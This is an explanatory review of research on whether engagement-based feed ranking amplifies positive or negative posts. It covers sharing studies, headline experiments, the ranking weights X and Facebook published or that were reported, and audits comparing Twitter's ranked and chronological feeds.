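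A word that refers to opponents isn't necessarily negative. One of the most shared posts by a liberal outlet announced, without emotional language, that President Trump "HAS BEEN IMPEACHED", and many of the 82,886 people who shared it were presumably pleased. Still, much of the response to posts about opponents was hostile. Each word about opponents was associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook, and with more "haha" reactions. Words about the author's own side were associated with 57% more "love" reactions.

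*Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025), a study of about 4.7 million tweets and 2.4 million Facebook posts by members of Congress between 2009 and 2022, reports that partisan and negative messages attract extra engagement. In *Entrepreneurs of conflict* (2026), Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood used a language model to separate personal attacks from criticism of policy in public statements by members of the 2023–2025 Congress. On X, posts with personal attacks averaged 606 retweets and 2,369 likes, compared with 244 retweets and 760 likes for posts that criticised policy.

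Both kinds of post are negative, so valence alone can't explain that gap. Fame might explain some of it. Most legislators used personal attacks in less than 1% of their communications, and a few used them heavily. If those few have large followings, their attacks will get many retweets regardless of how people feel about insults. Jacob and colleagues report these figures as simple averages, not adjusted for each legislator's following, and they do not compare attacks with positive posts.

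Hostility doesn't always get the most engagement in politics, either. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* looks at posts by partisan accounts around the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump on 13 July 2024 and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race eight days later. Hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became a much better predictor immediately after these events.

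Researchers have also reached different conclusions about which political side shares more hostility. Watson and colleagues found that negativity had a larger effect on Facebook for right-leaning newspapers (122% more posts) than for left-leaning ones (70%). But *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* found that liberals retweeted more of the toxic tweets by members of Congress. Rathje and colleagues found no overall difference between liberal and conservative accounts in the effect of words about opponents.

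### Clicking on a headline

All these studies compare posts that differ in many ways besides emotion. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, point out that the author, topic and time of publication can distort such comparisons. Experiments by Upworthy, a website that became famous for its clickable headlines, avoid these problems. Between January 2013 and April 2015, the site showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded how many clicked each one.

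*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three more clicks per 10,000 views. The effect on any one headline is small, but it is much better evidence of cause and effect than the retweet studies. It appeared even on a site that presented itself as a source of positive news.

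The headlines in each test all led to the same story, so the experiments show that negative wording attracts clicks, not that readers prefer stories about bad events. For example, an editor might get more readers for a story about a rescued dog by mentioning the cruelty it had escaped.

The results for particular emotions don't match what researchers usually find about sharing. Words that expressed sadness raised the click rate, words that expressed joy or fear lowered it, and words that expressed anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is because people click in private but share in public, so they may read a sad story that they wouldn't show their friends. Moral language also lowered the click rate on Upworthy, while moral-emotional words were associated with more shares in Rathje's data, although the two teams used different word lists.

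### Likes and comments

According to *Signals in the Noise* (2025), earlier research generally found that positive posts attract likes and negative posts attract comments. In *Audience Responses to Online Public Shaming in Online Environments*, people read a tweet and said how likely they were to respond to it. They were more willing to like and share a happy tweet about a wedding during the pandemic than a control tweet, and more willing to comment on a tweet that shamed someone for breaking pandemic rules. These were stated intentions, and people may behave differently when a shaming tweet appears in their own feed.

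People's behaviour gives this pattern some support. Rathje and colleagues found that words about political opponents strongly predicted comments as well as shares. But there are clear exceptions. Negative news posts got fewer comments as well as fewer reactions in Talaga's data. Personal attacks by members of Congress outperformed policy criticism by more in likes (about 3.1 to 1) than in retweets (about 2.5 to 1). Likes can therefore favour hostile posts when the audience agrees with them.

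### Instagram and other platforms

Comparing platforms is difficult because people use them for different things. Masciantonio, Heiser and Cherbonnier (2025), in *Unveiling the Positivity Bias on Social Media*, dealt with this by asking 312 people to recall an event from their lives. Each participant then imagined telling a group of friends about it and posting about it on one randomly assigned platform (Facebook, Instagram or X). The researchers registered their plan before running the study.

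People wrote more negative messages for X than for Instagram or Facebook, but what they posted did not differ significantly from what they told their friends. Masciantonio and colleagues conclude that cheerful posting may be the ordinary self-presentation people practise in conversation, rather than something social media causes.

This study is about what people choose to post, as are four earlier experiments by Masciantonio and Bourguignon with 449 participants in total. None of them measured what other users like or share.

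There is little direct evidence about likes and comments on Instagram. Watson, Rathje and Talaga all drew their data from Facebook, Twitter or both, and they analysed text, whereas Instagram is built around images. Research on other visual material offers only a rough guide. *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) cites work in which people were more likely to share videos that aroused strong feeling, and whether the feeling was positive or negative made little difference. It also cites a review of many studies that found some evidence that strong feeling and positive feeling both cause engagement. Neither finding is specific to Instagram, so the claim that its users reward positive posts is mostly an extrapolation from other platforms.

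*Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent* (2026) studies a network where users label their posts with emotions. Every category of emotion was more common than usual in users' feeds before they posted in that category, and the increase was largest for positivity. Contagion could produce this pattern, but so could similar people following each other, as in Ferrara and Yang's study. The finding also covers only what users post, so we would need separate evidence about which posts they share.

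### Why people share

People may share positive content because they want to look good. Berger and Milkman explained their result this way, since someone who emails a colleague an article about a scientific discovery may hope to seem thoughtful and well informed. The explanation also fits the cheerful stories that Masciantonio's participants told both to friends and online. But the same motive could lead people to share political attacks, which Rathje and colleagues argue can make someone look like a loyal member of their own side. This seems plausible, but it means we can use the explanation to predict what people will share only if we already know what their audience admires.

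A second possibility is that valence matters less than *arousal*, the degree to which an emotion stirs people to act. Awe and anger are high in arousal, while sadness and contentment are low. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* presents arousal as the clearer explanation of why some emotions spread further than others. This explanation fits the most-emailed list, where anger and anxiety helped articles make the list even though positive articles did better overall. It might even fit Ferrara and Yang's finding that negative tweets did no better than neutral ones, since common words in the negative tweets included "bored" and "lonely". It fits the Upworthy tests badly, because sadness raised the click rate and fear lowered it. Perhaps arousal affects what people share more than what they read.

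People may also share bad news because it is useful. A warning about a burglar or a contaminated medicine can protect whoever receives it. This fits the results for local news and for family and home in Watson's data, and the mixed results for sport, where a defeat rarely calls for precautions. The explanation doesn't obviously fit Upworthy, where words that expressed fear put readers off, but a site that specialised in uplifting stories may have published few practical warnings. *News source bias and sentiment on social media* lists proposed reasons why negative posts spread, including the salience of threats, the surprise of seeing someone violate shared values, and the lack of any penalty for breaking social norms online.

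Group identity fits the political results best. It explains why words about opponents mattered far more than negative words in general, and why solidarity mattered more when a party's leadership was in trouble. It also fits Watson and colleagues' finding that negativity increased sharing more for articles about the other side's politicians than for articles about the readers' own. This difference appeared in seven of their eight datasets and was statistically significant in five.

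The main difficulty for this explanation is Talaga's finding that negative political posts got 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments than other political posts. But the researchers did not separate bad news about opponents from bad news about the audience's own side. Conservatives might eagerly share a story about a Democratic scandal and ignore one about a Republican scandal, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

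Each of these explanations can be true of some posts, but none implies a general preference for positive material. The argument that training on reactions will make a feed more positive depends on such a preference, and the evidence does not support it. Positive posts did better in some settings, but negative material often did better in news and politics, and for some actions there was no clear difference.

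| Content | Platform | Action | What did better | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | Email | Making the most-emailed list | Positive, though anger and anxiety also helped | Berger and Milkman |
| Tweets without links or media | Twitter | Retweets and favourites, among tweets that got any | Positive | Ferrara and Yang |
| Emotional tweets, random sample | Twitter | Retweets | Positive | Hansen and colleagues |
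| Emotional tweets about a climate summit | Twitter | Retweets | Negative | Hansen and colleagues |
| Newspaper articles | Facebook and Twitter | Posting a link | Negative | Watson and colleagues |
| News outlets' own posts | Facebook | Reactions and comments | Posts that were not negative | Talaga and colleagues |
| News outlets' own posts | Facebook | Shares | No clear difference | Talaga and colleagues |
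| Public figures' tweets | Twitter | Retweets | Negative | Schöne and colleagues |
| Ordinary users' tweets | Twitter | Retweets | No clear difference between positive and negative | Schöne and colleagues |
| Posts by US news outlets and members of Congress | Facebook and Twitter | Shares and retweets | Negative, and above all posts about opponents | Rathje and colleagues |
| Headlines for the same story | Upworthy's website | Clicks | Negative | Robertson and colleagues |

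## How a recommender turns reactions into a ranking

When users prefer cheerful posts, their feeds become more cheerful only if the ranking software gives enough weight to the reactions that express this preference. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that the software predicts how each user will respond to each post, on the assumption that people respond to what they want to see. In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of response, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

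### From candidate posts to a feed

X, called Twitter until July 2023, is the easiest platform to describe because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. According to X (2026), one model built on the company's Grok AI ranks both kinds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author used AI to trace the August 2026 version of the code, reports that the software gathers a few thousand candidates, picks 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares in case a later check removes some.

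For each candidate post, the model makes about sixty predictions, such as how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link or report it. It learns from records of what people did when they saw earlier posts. If people with similar histories liked similar posts in 6 out of 100 views, the model should predict a probability of about 0.06 that the user will like this one.

The software then combines the predictions into a single score:

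score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the post and a is an action, such as a like. P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that the user will take that action on seeing the post, and wₐ is the weight of the action. The software multiplies each probability by its weight, and the Σ means that it adds up the results. The model learns the probabilities from data, but the company chooses the weights. Milli and colleagues note that platforms compare ranking algorithms in randomised tests to find the ones that keep users coming back.

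X also adjusts the scores for reasons mostly unrelated to how people react. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, so that one busy account can't fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of theirs.

The software puts the highest-scoring posts in the feed, and whatever the user does next becomes new data for the model. A post that nobody sees produces no data, so a good post could stay out of feeds indefinitely. X tries to prevent this by moving some little-seen posts from small accounts up to around 15th place in the feed.

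### The same reactions, opposite feeds

Changing one weight can reverse the order of two posts, as in the earlier example of likes and comments. The formula shows how large the change has to be. Suppose the model makes these predictions about one user and two posts:

| Post | Like | Share | Reply | Score with all weights at 1 | Score with replies weighted 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.074 | 0.110 |
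| Angry | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.240 |

The cheerful post ranks first if all actions count equally, but the angry post moves ahead once a reply counts more than 1.875 times as much as a like. Designers who valued a reply at ten likes, or even two, would therefore put the angry post first. They might have no interest in anger and simply want people to talk to each other.

The same weights can also have opposite effects on different users. Another user might be just as likely to like and share each post but rarely reply, with a reply probability of 0.001 for both. Even with replies weighted 10, the cheerful post now ranks higher, with a score of 0.080 against 0.050 for the angry post. A platform could therefore amplify angry posts for users who reply often and cheerful posts for those who rarely do, and an average over all users might show no amplification.

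### Small differences at the top of the ranking

Because a feed shows only the highest-scoring candidates, it can exaggerate a small difference in average scores. Suppose half the candidates are cheerful and half are angry. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, but the cheerful posts score 0.2 higher on average. A randomly chosen cheerful post would outscore a randomly chosen angry one only about 56% of the time.

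Cheerful posts would make up 54% of the top half of the ranking, 59% of the top 10% and about 63% of the top 1%. The share grows because a bell curve thins out quickly far from its centre, so a small shift makes a large proportional difference there. A user of X sees roughly the top 1%, or 35 posts out of a few thousand.

Even a slight preference for cheerful posts could therefore make feeds visibly more positive, but a slight preference for angry posts would grow in the same way. A wider spread of scores can also outweigh a lower average, as in the earlier example of share rates. Suppose angry posts still score 0.2 lower on average, but their scores vary more (standard deviation 1.2) because people tend either to ignore them or to respond strongly. Cheerful posts would still make up 54% of the top half, but only about 34% of the top 1%. Real scores won't follow neat bell curves, and adjustments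 like X's limit on repeated authors can change the mix again.

### Facebook's emoji reactions

In 2016 Facebook added Love, Haha, Wow, Sad and Angry to its Like button. Its software could now have distinguished pleasant reactions from unpleasant ones, but at first the weights ignored the difference. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, used internal documents to trace how the company changed them:

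| Period | Like | Love | Sad | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Facebook originally reasoned that posts with many emoji reactions tended to keep people engaged. Counting these reactions is a sensible way to measure interest, but Facebook's method gave a post with 20 angry reactions as much credit as one with 100 likes.

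The weights alone don't show that Facebook's formula favoured anger. According to one of the documents, in 2020 people clicked Love about 11 billion times a week and Angry 429 million times. With equal weights, Love reactions would have added about 25 times as much to posts' scores in total as Angry reactions. The problem was that posts that received angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, as Facebook's data scientists found in 2019.

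After Facebook set the weight of the Angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were just as active as before. This is some of the best evidence that changing one weight can change what people see. It doesn't quite show that feeds became more positive, because a feed can contain less misinformation without containing more good news. Facebook also raised the weights of Love and Sad, so a post about a death could still gain from the reactions it drew.

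An angry post could also rise through its comments. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, reported that the formula Facebook introduced in 2018 gave a "significant" comment 30 points and a like one point. If Facebook had removed the Angry reaction from the formula but still counted comments, a long argument could still have raised a post's score.

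### The weights X has published

Twitter first released part of its ranking code in the spring of 2023. Messing reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that, compared with a retweet, a like counted half as much, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to 75 times as much. Twitter soon revised the file, and *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the weight of a reply as 13.5, half the original figure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes the high weight on negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet", and welcomes it as a way for users to improve their feeds.

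X published new code in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes the list of actions the model predicted, but the release appeared to leave out their weights. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers complained that the release was of little use to anyone trying to understand the platform. X added the weights on 13 August. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like", 2026) gives one of the fullest lists of them.

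| Predicted action | 2023, after the revision | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (formerly retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | Not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, together with muting and blocking | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | See above | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | See above | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

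People quickly misread these weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) presented them to marketers as points per action, so that one copied link would equal 40 likes. Others calculated that a single report cancels 468 likes. Antipov writes that X's developers added a note on 14 August explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of actual reactions. X's model predicts reports, on average, at less than a thousandth of the rate of likes, so a report needs a large weight to make any difference. With weights of 234 for reports and 0.5 for likes, predicted reports would on average subtract less than half of what predicted likes add.

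*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* makes a similar mistake when it infers from the 2023 weights that "controversial content systematically outranks agreeable content". A reply had 27 times the weight of a like, but if people are 27 times less likely to reply than to like, replies and likes contribute equally to the average post's score. Whether controversial posts rank higher than agreeable ones depends on how much more likely people are to reply to them.

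404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has said the algorithm once favoured replies but that "this is no longer true". The published weights support part of this. A reply had 54 times the weight of a like in the first 2023 version, 27 times after the revision and 10 times in August 2026. But 10 times is still enough to put the angry post first in the example above. With X's August weights, and with shares counted as reposts, the angry post scores 0.125 and the cheerful post 0.060.

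Negative feedback can reverse the order again, even if the user rarely gives it. Suppose the user has a 1 in 400 chance of clicking "not interested" on the angry post and a 1 in 2,000 chance of clicking it on the cheerful one. This subtracts 0.108 from the angry post's score and about 0.022 from the cheerful post's, so the cheerful post ranks first with a score of 0.038, against 0.017 for the angry one. Outsiders can try out the weights like this, but they can't calculate what X's feed favours in practice without the model's predictions for real users.

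X has continued to change the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports that by December 2026 the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. Mick describes this as a larger penalty. It had grown relative to copying a link, which is still at 20, but had shrunk slightly relative to a like, whose weight had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. "Not interested" had about 86 times the weight of a like in August and about 79 times by December.

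### What the buttons can't record

The software can learn only from the actions it records, however carefully a company sets its weights. A Like button with no Dislike button doesn't distinguish people who dislike a post from people who don't care about it. Suppose 100 people see each of two posts, and five like each one. The other 95 are indifferent to the first post but hate the second. The records are identical, so a model that learns only from likes has no basis for ranking one post above the other.

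X has negative buttons, but a click on "not interested" doesn't mean the post was unpleasant. Someone might use it to get rid of a stranger's holiday photos but never on upsetting news about a war, because they want to stay informed. If many people behave like this, a heavier penalty for "not interested" could make the feed less cheerful.

Replies are even harder to interpret. A post announcing a baby's birth may get 20 congratulatory replies, and a post insulting a football club may get 20 insults. If the model predicts only whether someone will reply, both posts get the same credit. A company could have a language model read the replies and count hostile ones differently, but the company would have to decide which kinds of disagreement to discourage.

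X has tried a simpler approach, considering who is likely to reply. In July 2026 it gave more visibility to posts by people who follow each other. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) quotes Bier's explanation that users had been seeing too few friends in their replies, which made the reply section feel "like a battleground with people you don't recognize". In the August code, the weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. This probably favours friendlier conversations, but the bonus applies equally when friends argue.

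X has also developed labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says that if a post is labelled as pushing for replies, predicted replies don't count towards its score. This could lower the ranking of posts written to start a fight, but also of harmless ones that ask people to name their favourite biscuit. Mick found most of the necessary code switched on in December, but could not confirm that the final step was in use.

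The same release included an unused rule that X calls "negativity". It would cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70%, including those that get more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. The idea has some support in the 2014 Twitter data, in which positive tweets had a larger lead in favourites than in retweets. But the rule would work poorly for politics. In Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood's study of members of Congress, posts with personal attacks averaged about 26 retweets per 100 likes, and posts that criticised policy averaged about 32. Both are far above the limit, and by this ratio the personal attacks look less negative than the policy criticism.

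Viewing time can be measured without anyone pressing a button, but it is an even weaker sign of how people feel. In the August code, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score. Ten predicted seconds would add 0.04, more than the 0.03 that the cheerful post in the example gains from its 6% chance of a like. People may spend those ten seconds enjoying a joke or staring at a car crash. Viewing time may soon matter more, because X's owner, Elon Musk, has said the company is developing models that better predict it and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

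### Adding other signals to the score

Platforms can also rank posts by things other than engagement. One option is to ask users. A platform shows a small sample of people a question such as "Do you want to see more posts like this?" and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. It can then add the prediction to the score, with a weight of its own. Another is to rate quality, for example by scoring news publishers on their standards of reporting. The score then becomes:

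score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i) + w_s × S(u, i) + w_q × Q(i)

S is the predicted survey answer and Q is the quality rating. Suppose the probability that the user would say yes is 0.8 for the cheerful post and 0.3 for the angry one. In the earlier example with replies weighted 10, the angry post scored 0.240 and the cheerful one 0.110. If the survey term has a weight of 0.2, the angry post still ranks first, with 0.300 against 0.270. With a weight of 0.3, the cheerful post ranks first, with 0.350 against 0.330. A company can therefore truthfully say that it takes users' wishes into account while giving them too little weight to change the order.

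For *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Cunningham and colleagues brought together 18 people, including staff from seven major platforms, to discuss 20 propositions about ranking for a day. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people more likely to keep using a platform. They also found that adding quality ratings and survey answers could increase retention further, so a company doesn't necessarily lose users by looking beyond engagement.

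The workshop participants reported less encouraging results for broader effects. Changes to ranking could alter how often people reported particular experiences, such as harassment, but they seldom changed users' satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. Few people used the controls that platforms gave them, but the choices of those who did agreed well with survey answers and quality ratings. Most participants worked on ranking and had seen results that companies don't publish, so their judgement is valuable, but outsiders can't check all of it.

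Using some of these signals can reduce activity. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, New York Times, 2020) describes how Facebook surveyed users about whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The company trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad, and tested a version of the feed that moved them down. Users saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often, so the company chose a weaker version. Removing the Angry reaction had not reduced activity, perhaps because it changed the feed less. The survey model could affect any post that people thought harmful, including ones they enjoyed reading.

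According to the same article, Facebook scored news publishers on the quality of their journalism, but these scores normally played a small part in the ranking. After the American election of November 2020, the company temporarily gave them more weight, and mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible while highly partisan pages became less so. The change could well have made the feed more accurate without making it more cheerful, since mainstream news also consists largely of bad news.

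*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the weighted sum but replaced the predicted actions with a language model's ratings of how strongly each post expressed 19 human values, including caring, achievement and pleasure. The weights reflected how much of each value the user wanted. The researchers tested this on people's own X feeds in two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. In 188 of the re-ranked feeds, the average correlation between the new order and X's was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

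Participants could tell the new feed from X's own, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. The experiments did not test whether people would keep using the feed they had asked for. Choosing values is also different from choosing a mood. Someone who turns up "caring" may see more appeals for flood victims, which are kind but not cheerful.

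## What audits of ranked feeds have found

Sharing data and ranking weights give indirect evidence of what a feed will favour. Researchers can check directly with an audit, which compares the posts that a platform's ranking chose for a user with the posts the same user would have seen in a chronological feed. If training on reactions makes feeds more positive, the ranked feed should contain more positive posts. Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 and found that the ranked feed did not contain more positive posts than the chronological one.

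### Comparing two feeds

The 806 participants were American Twitter users who could take part up to four times. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while covering the page so they couldn't read it. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. This produced 1,730 pairs of feeds. Participants then read the tweets from both feeds in random order and said how angry, anxious, happy and sad each tweet's author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

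This design controls for the user's choice of accounts. Someone who follows many furious commentators will see furious tweets in both feeds, so that choice can't explain a difference between the feeds.

Among those accounts, though, the chronological feed favours the ones that post most often, so it is not a neutral sample of what they all write. The supplement to Milli and colleagues' paper lists the accounts that appeared most in each feed. The news agency Reuters had 532 tweets in the chronological feeds and 14 in the ranked ones. Readers may have found Reuters dull, but an agency that tweets all day would dominate a feed of the newest posts whatever readers thought of it.

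The ranked tweets were also older and more popular. The median ranked tweet was 15 hours old and had 744 likes, while the median chronological tweet was about an hour and a half old and had 39 likes. Accounts that participants followed wrote 57% of the ranked tweets and 69% of the chronological ones. (The second figure is below 100% presumably because people retweet and reply to accounts that their followers don't follow.) The audit therefore measures the combined effect of choosing older and more popular tweets, showing fewer tweets from the busiest accounts and showing more from accounts that participants didn't follow.

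Over a longer period, ranking changes the chronological feed used as the baseline. People follow accounts they discover in the ranked feed, and those accounts then appear in their chronological feed. Writers may also learn to produce what the ranking promotes. If the ranking had already made everyone's tweets angrier by 2023, both feeds would contain the extra anger, and comparing them would not reveal it.

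### More anger, but no more happiness

The simplest way to read the results is to count the tweets in which participants saw at least a slight trace of each emotion.

| Emotion | Author expressed it, chronological | Author expressed it, ranked | Reader felt it, chronological | Reader felt it, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 18.4% | 26.0% | 15.2% | 19.5% |
| Anxiety | 23.2% | 27.9% | 20.2% | 22.3% |
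| Sadness | 17.0% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 19.1% |
| Happiness | 52.4% | 52.7% | 44.0% | 45.6% |

A hundred ranked tweets contained about eight more angry ones than a hundred chronological tweets, and practically the same number of happy ones.

The main analysis also accounts for how strong each emotion was, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Authors' anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed, anxiety 0.23 and sadness 0.22. Happiness was 0.02 higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.51). The standard deviations measure how much the average for the chronological feed varied between users. The increase in anger is therefore substantial compared with the differences between users, but it is only about 0.19 points on the scale from 0 to 4.

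The study is unlikely to have missed an effect on happiness because it was too small. Calculating back from the p-value gives a probable range for the true effect of about −0.03 to +0.06 standard deviations. Even the top of that range is far below the increase in anger.

The researchers had predicted that the ranking would amplify all four emotions, but the supplementary tables show that it did not amplify joyful tweets. A reader could easily miss this, because the written results mention only the three emotions that increased and the abstract says that the ranking amplifies "emotionally charged" content.

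Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, rate the tweet authors' emotions. Its ratings agreed with the participants' on negative emotions, but it rated the ranked tweets as less happy than the chronological ones, by a statistically significant 0.12 standard deviations. One possible reason is that GPT-4 was given only the text. The ranked feed had more videos (about 18 per 100 tweets, compared with 13), and a clip of a puppy captioned "Monday" looks happy only to someone who can watch it. The participants' ratings are probably the better guide to what people saw. GPT-4's are closer to the method of Ferrara and Yang, who scored text and left out tweets with media. Neither set of ratings suggests that the ranking amplified happy tweets.

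Happy tweets were twice as common as angry ones in Twitter's ranked feed, but happy tweets were about as common in the chronological feed. This suggests that the ranked feed contained many happy tweets because people wrote many of them, not because the ranking favoured them.

The increase in anger was largest for political tweets. Participants saw anger in 62% of them in the ranked feed, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and average anger was 0.75 standard deviations higher. The ranking hardly changed how many political tweets people saw, so it must have selected angrier ones. Participants saw no clear change in the happiness of political tweets, and GPT-4's ratings showed a decrease.

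### Could something else explain the anger?

An audit shows what a feed contained, but the company may have shown a post for reasons unrelated to users' reactions. In one audit of Twitter, Elon Musk's tweets appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked ones, or roughly 8% of all the ranked tweets. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to promote his tweets, which Musk denied.

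Musk's additional tweets could account for some of the increase in anger, but not all of it. They made up about 7% of the ranked feeds. Even if participants had seen anger in every one, that would have raised the share of angry tweets by only about 6 percentage points, less than the actual increase of 7.6. Many were surely not angry, so most of the increase must have come from other accounts.

News organisations lost the most places in the ranked feed. Because they post more bad news than good, this alone might have made the feed more pleasant. Some of the accounts that gained most, such as @historyinmemes and @vidsthatgohard, appear from their names to specialise in memes and funny videos, while others belong to political commentators. These changes could partly cancel out in an average, so the result for happiness doesn't mean that the ranking treated every kind of cheerful tweet alike.

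The participants were not typical of American Twitter users either. They were younger than the Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). The results were similar whether the researchers used the first five tweets of each feed or all ten. Milli and colleagues cite another audit of Twitter, by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), which found more emotional content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

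### What readers felt and what they wanted

Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, anxious and sad. They reasoned that platforms keep the versions of their software that bring people back, and that pleasant feelings should bring people back. This is close to the usual argument that feeds trained on reactions become positive. Readers felt happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, by 0.27, and slightly more anxious and sad.

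Readers could feel happier even though the people posting did not seem happier, because a post can evoke a feeling that its writer did not express. A supporter of one party may enjoy a furious attack on the other, and a video of a man falling off a jetty may amuse people even if whoever posted it expressed no feeling. The claim that ranking makes feeds "more positive" therefore has some support if it refers to readers' moods, but none from this audit if it refers to the posts. However, political tweets in the ranked feed made readers angrier than those in the chronological feed, and no happier.

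Overall, readers said they wanted 64.8% of the ranked tweets and 62.6% of the chronological ones. For political tweets, they wanted a smaller share of the ranked ones (55.7%) than of the chronological ones (59.8%), and they rejected 22% of the ranked ones compared with 16% of the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, but longer visits evidently don't prove that people want more of the political tweets they are shown.

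### Ranking by stated preference

The researchers used the same answers to build a third feed for each participant. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent, and −1 if the participant didn't want to see them. The ten highest-scoring tweets became the new feed, with ties broken at random. Because participants wanted more than 60% of the tweets, a typical person wanted more than ten, so the method mostly removed unwanted tweets and chose among the rest at random.

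In a second version, if a participant wanted to see two tweets equally and only one attacked the other political side, the one without the attack went first. The table shows how Twitter's ranking and both of these feeds differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
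| Author's happiness | +0.02 | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |

Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted produced a happier feed, which ranking by engagement had not. The basic version of this ranking still produced a slightly angrier feed than the chronological one, possibly because Twitter's ranking had already chosen half of the available tweets. Ten tweets drawn at random from that pool would have been about 0.24 standard deviations angrier than the chronological feed, and ranking by stated preferences cut this difference by about half. A random draw would have had almost no effect on happiness, so the increase in happiness came from using people's stated preferences.

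The stated-preference feed was less politically varied than Twitter's ranking. It was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. The version that broke ties against hostile tweets avoided most of the loss of variety, and greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

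Part of the difficulty may be that participants judged tweets one at a time. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that people distinguished what attracts engagement from what an ideal feed should prioritize, and thought about the balance of perspectives across the whole feed. A person could want to hear from both parties and still reject nearly every individual tweet from one of them. A feed built from those answers would then seem one-sided to that person.

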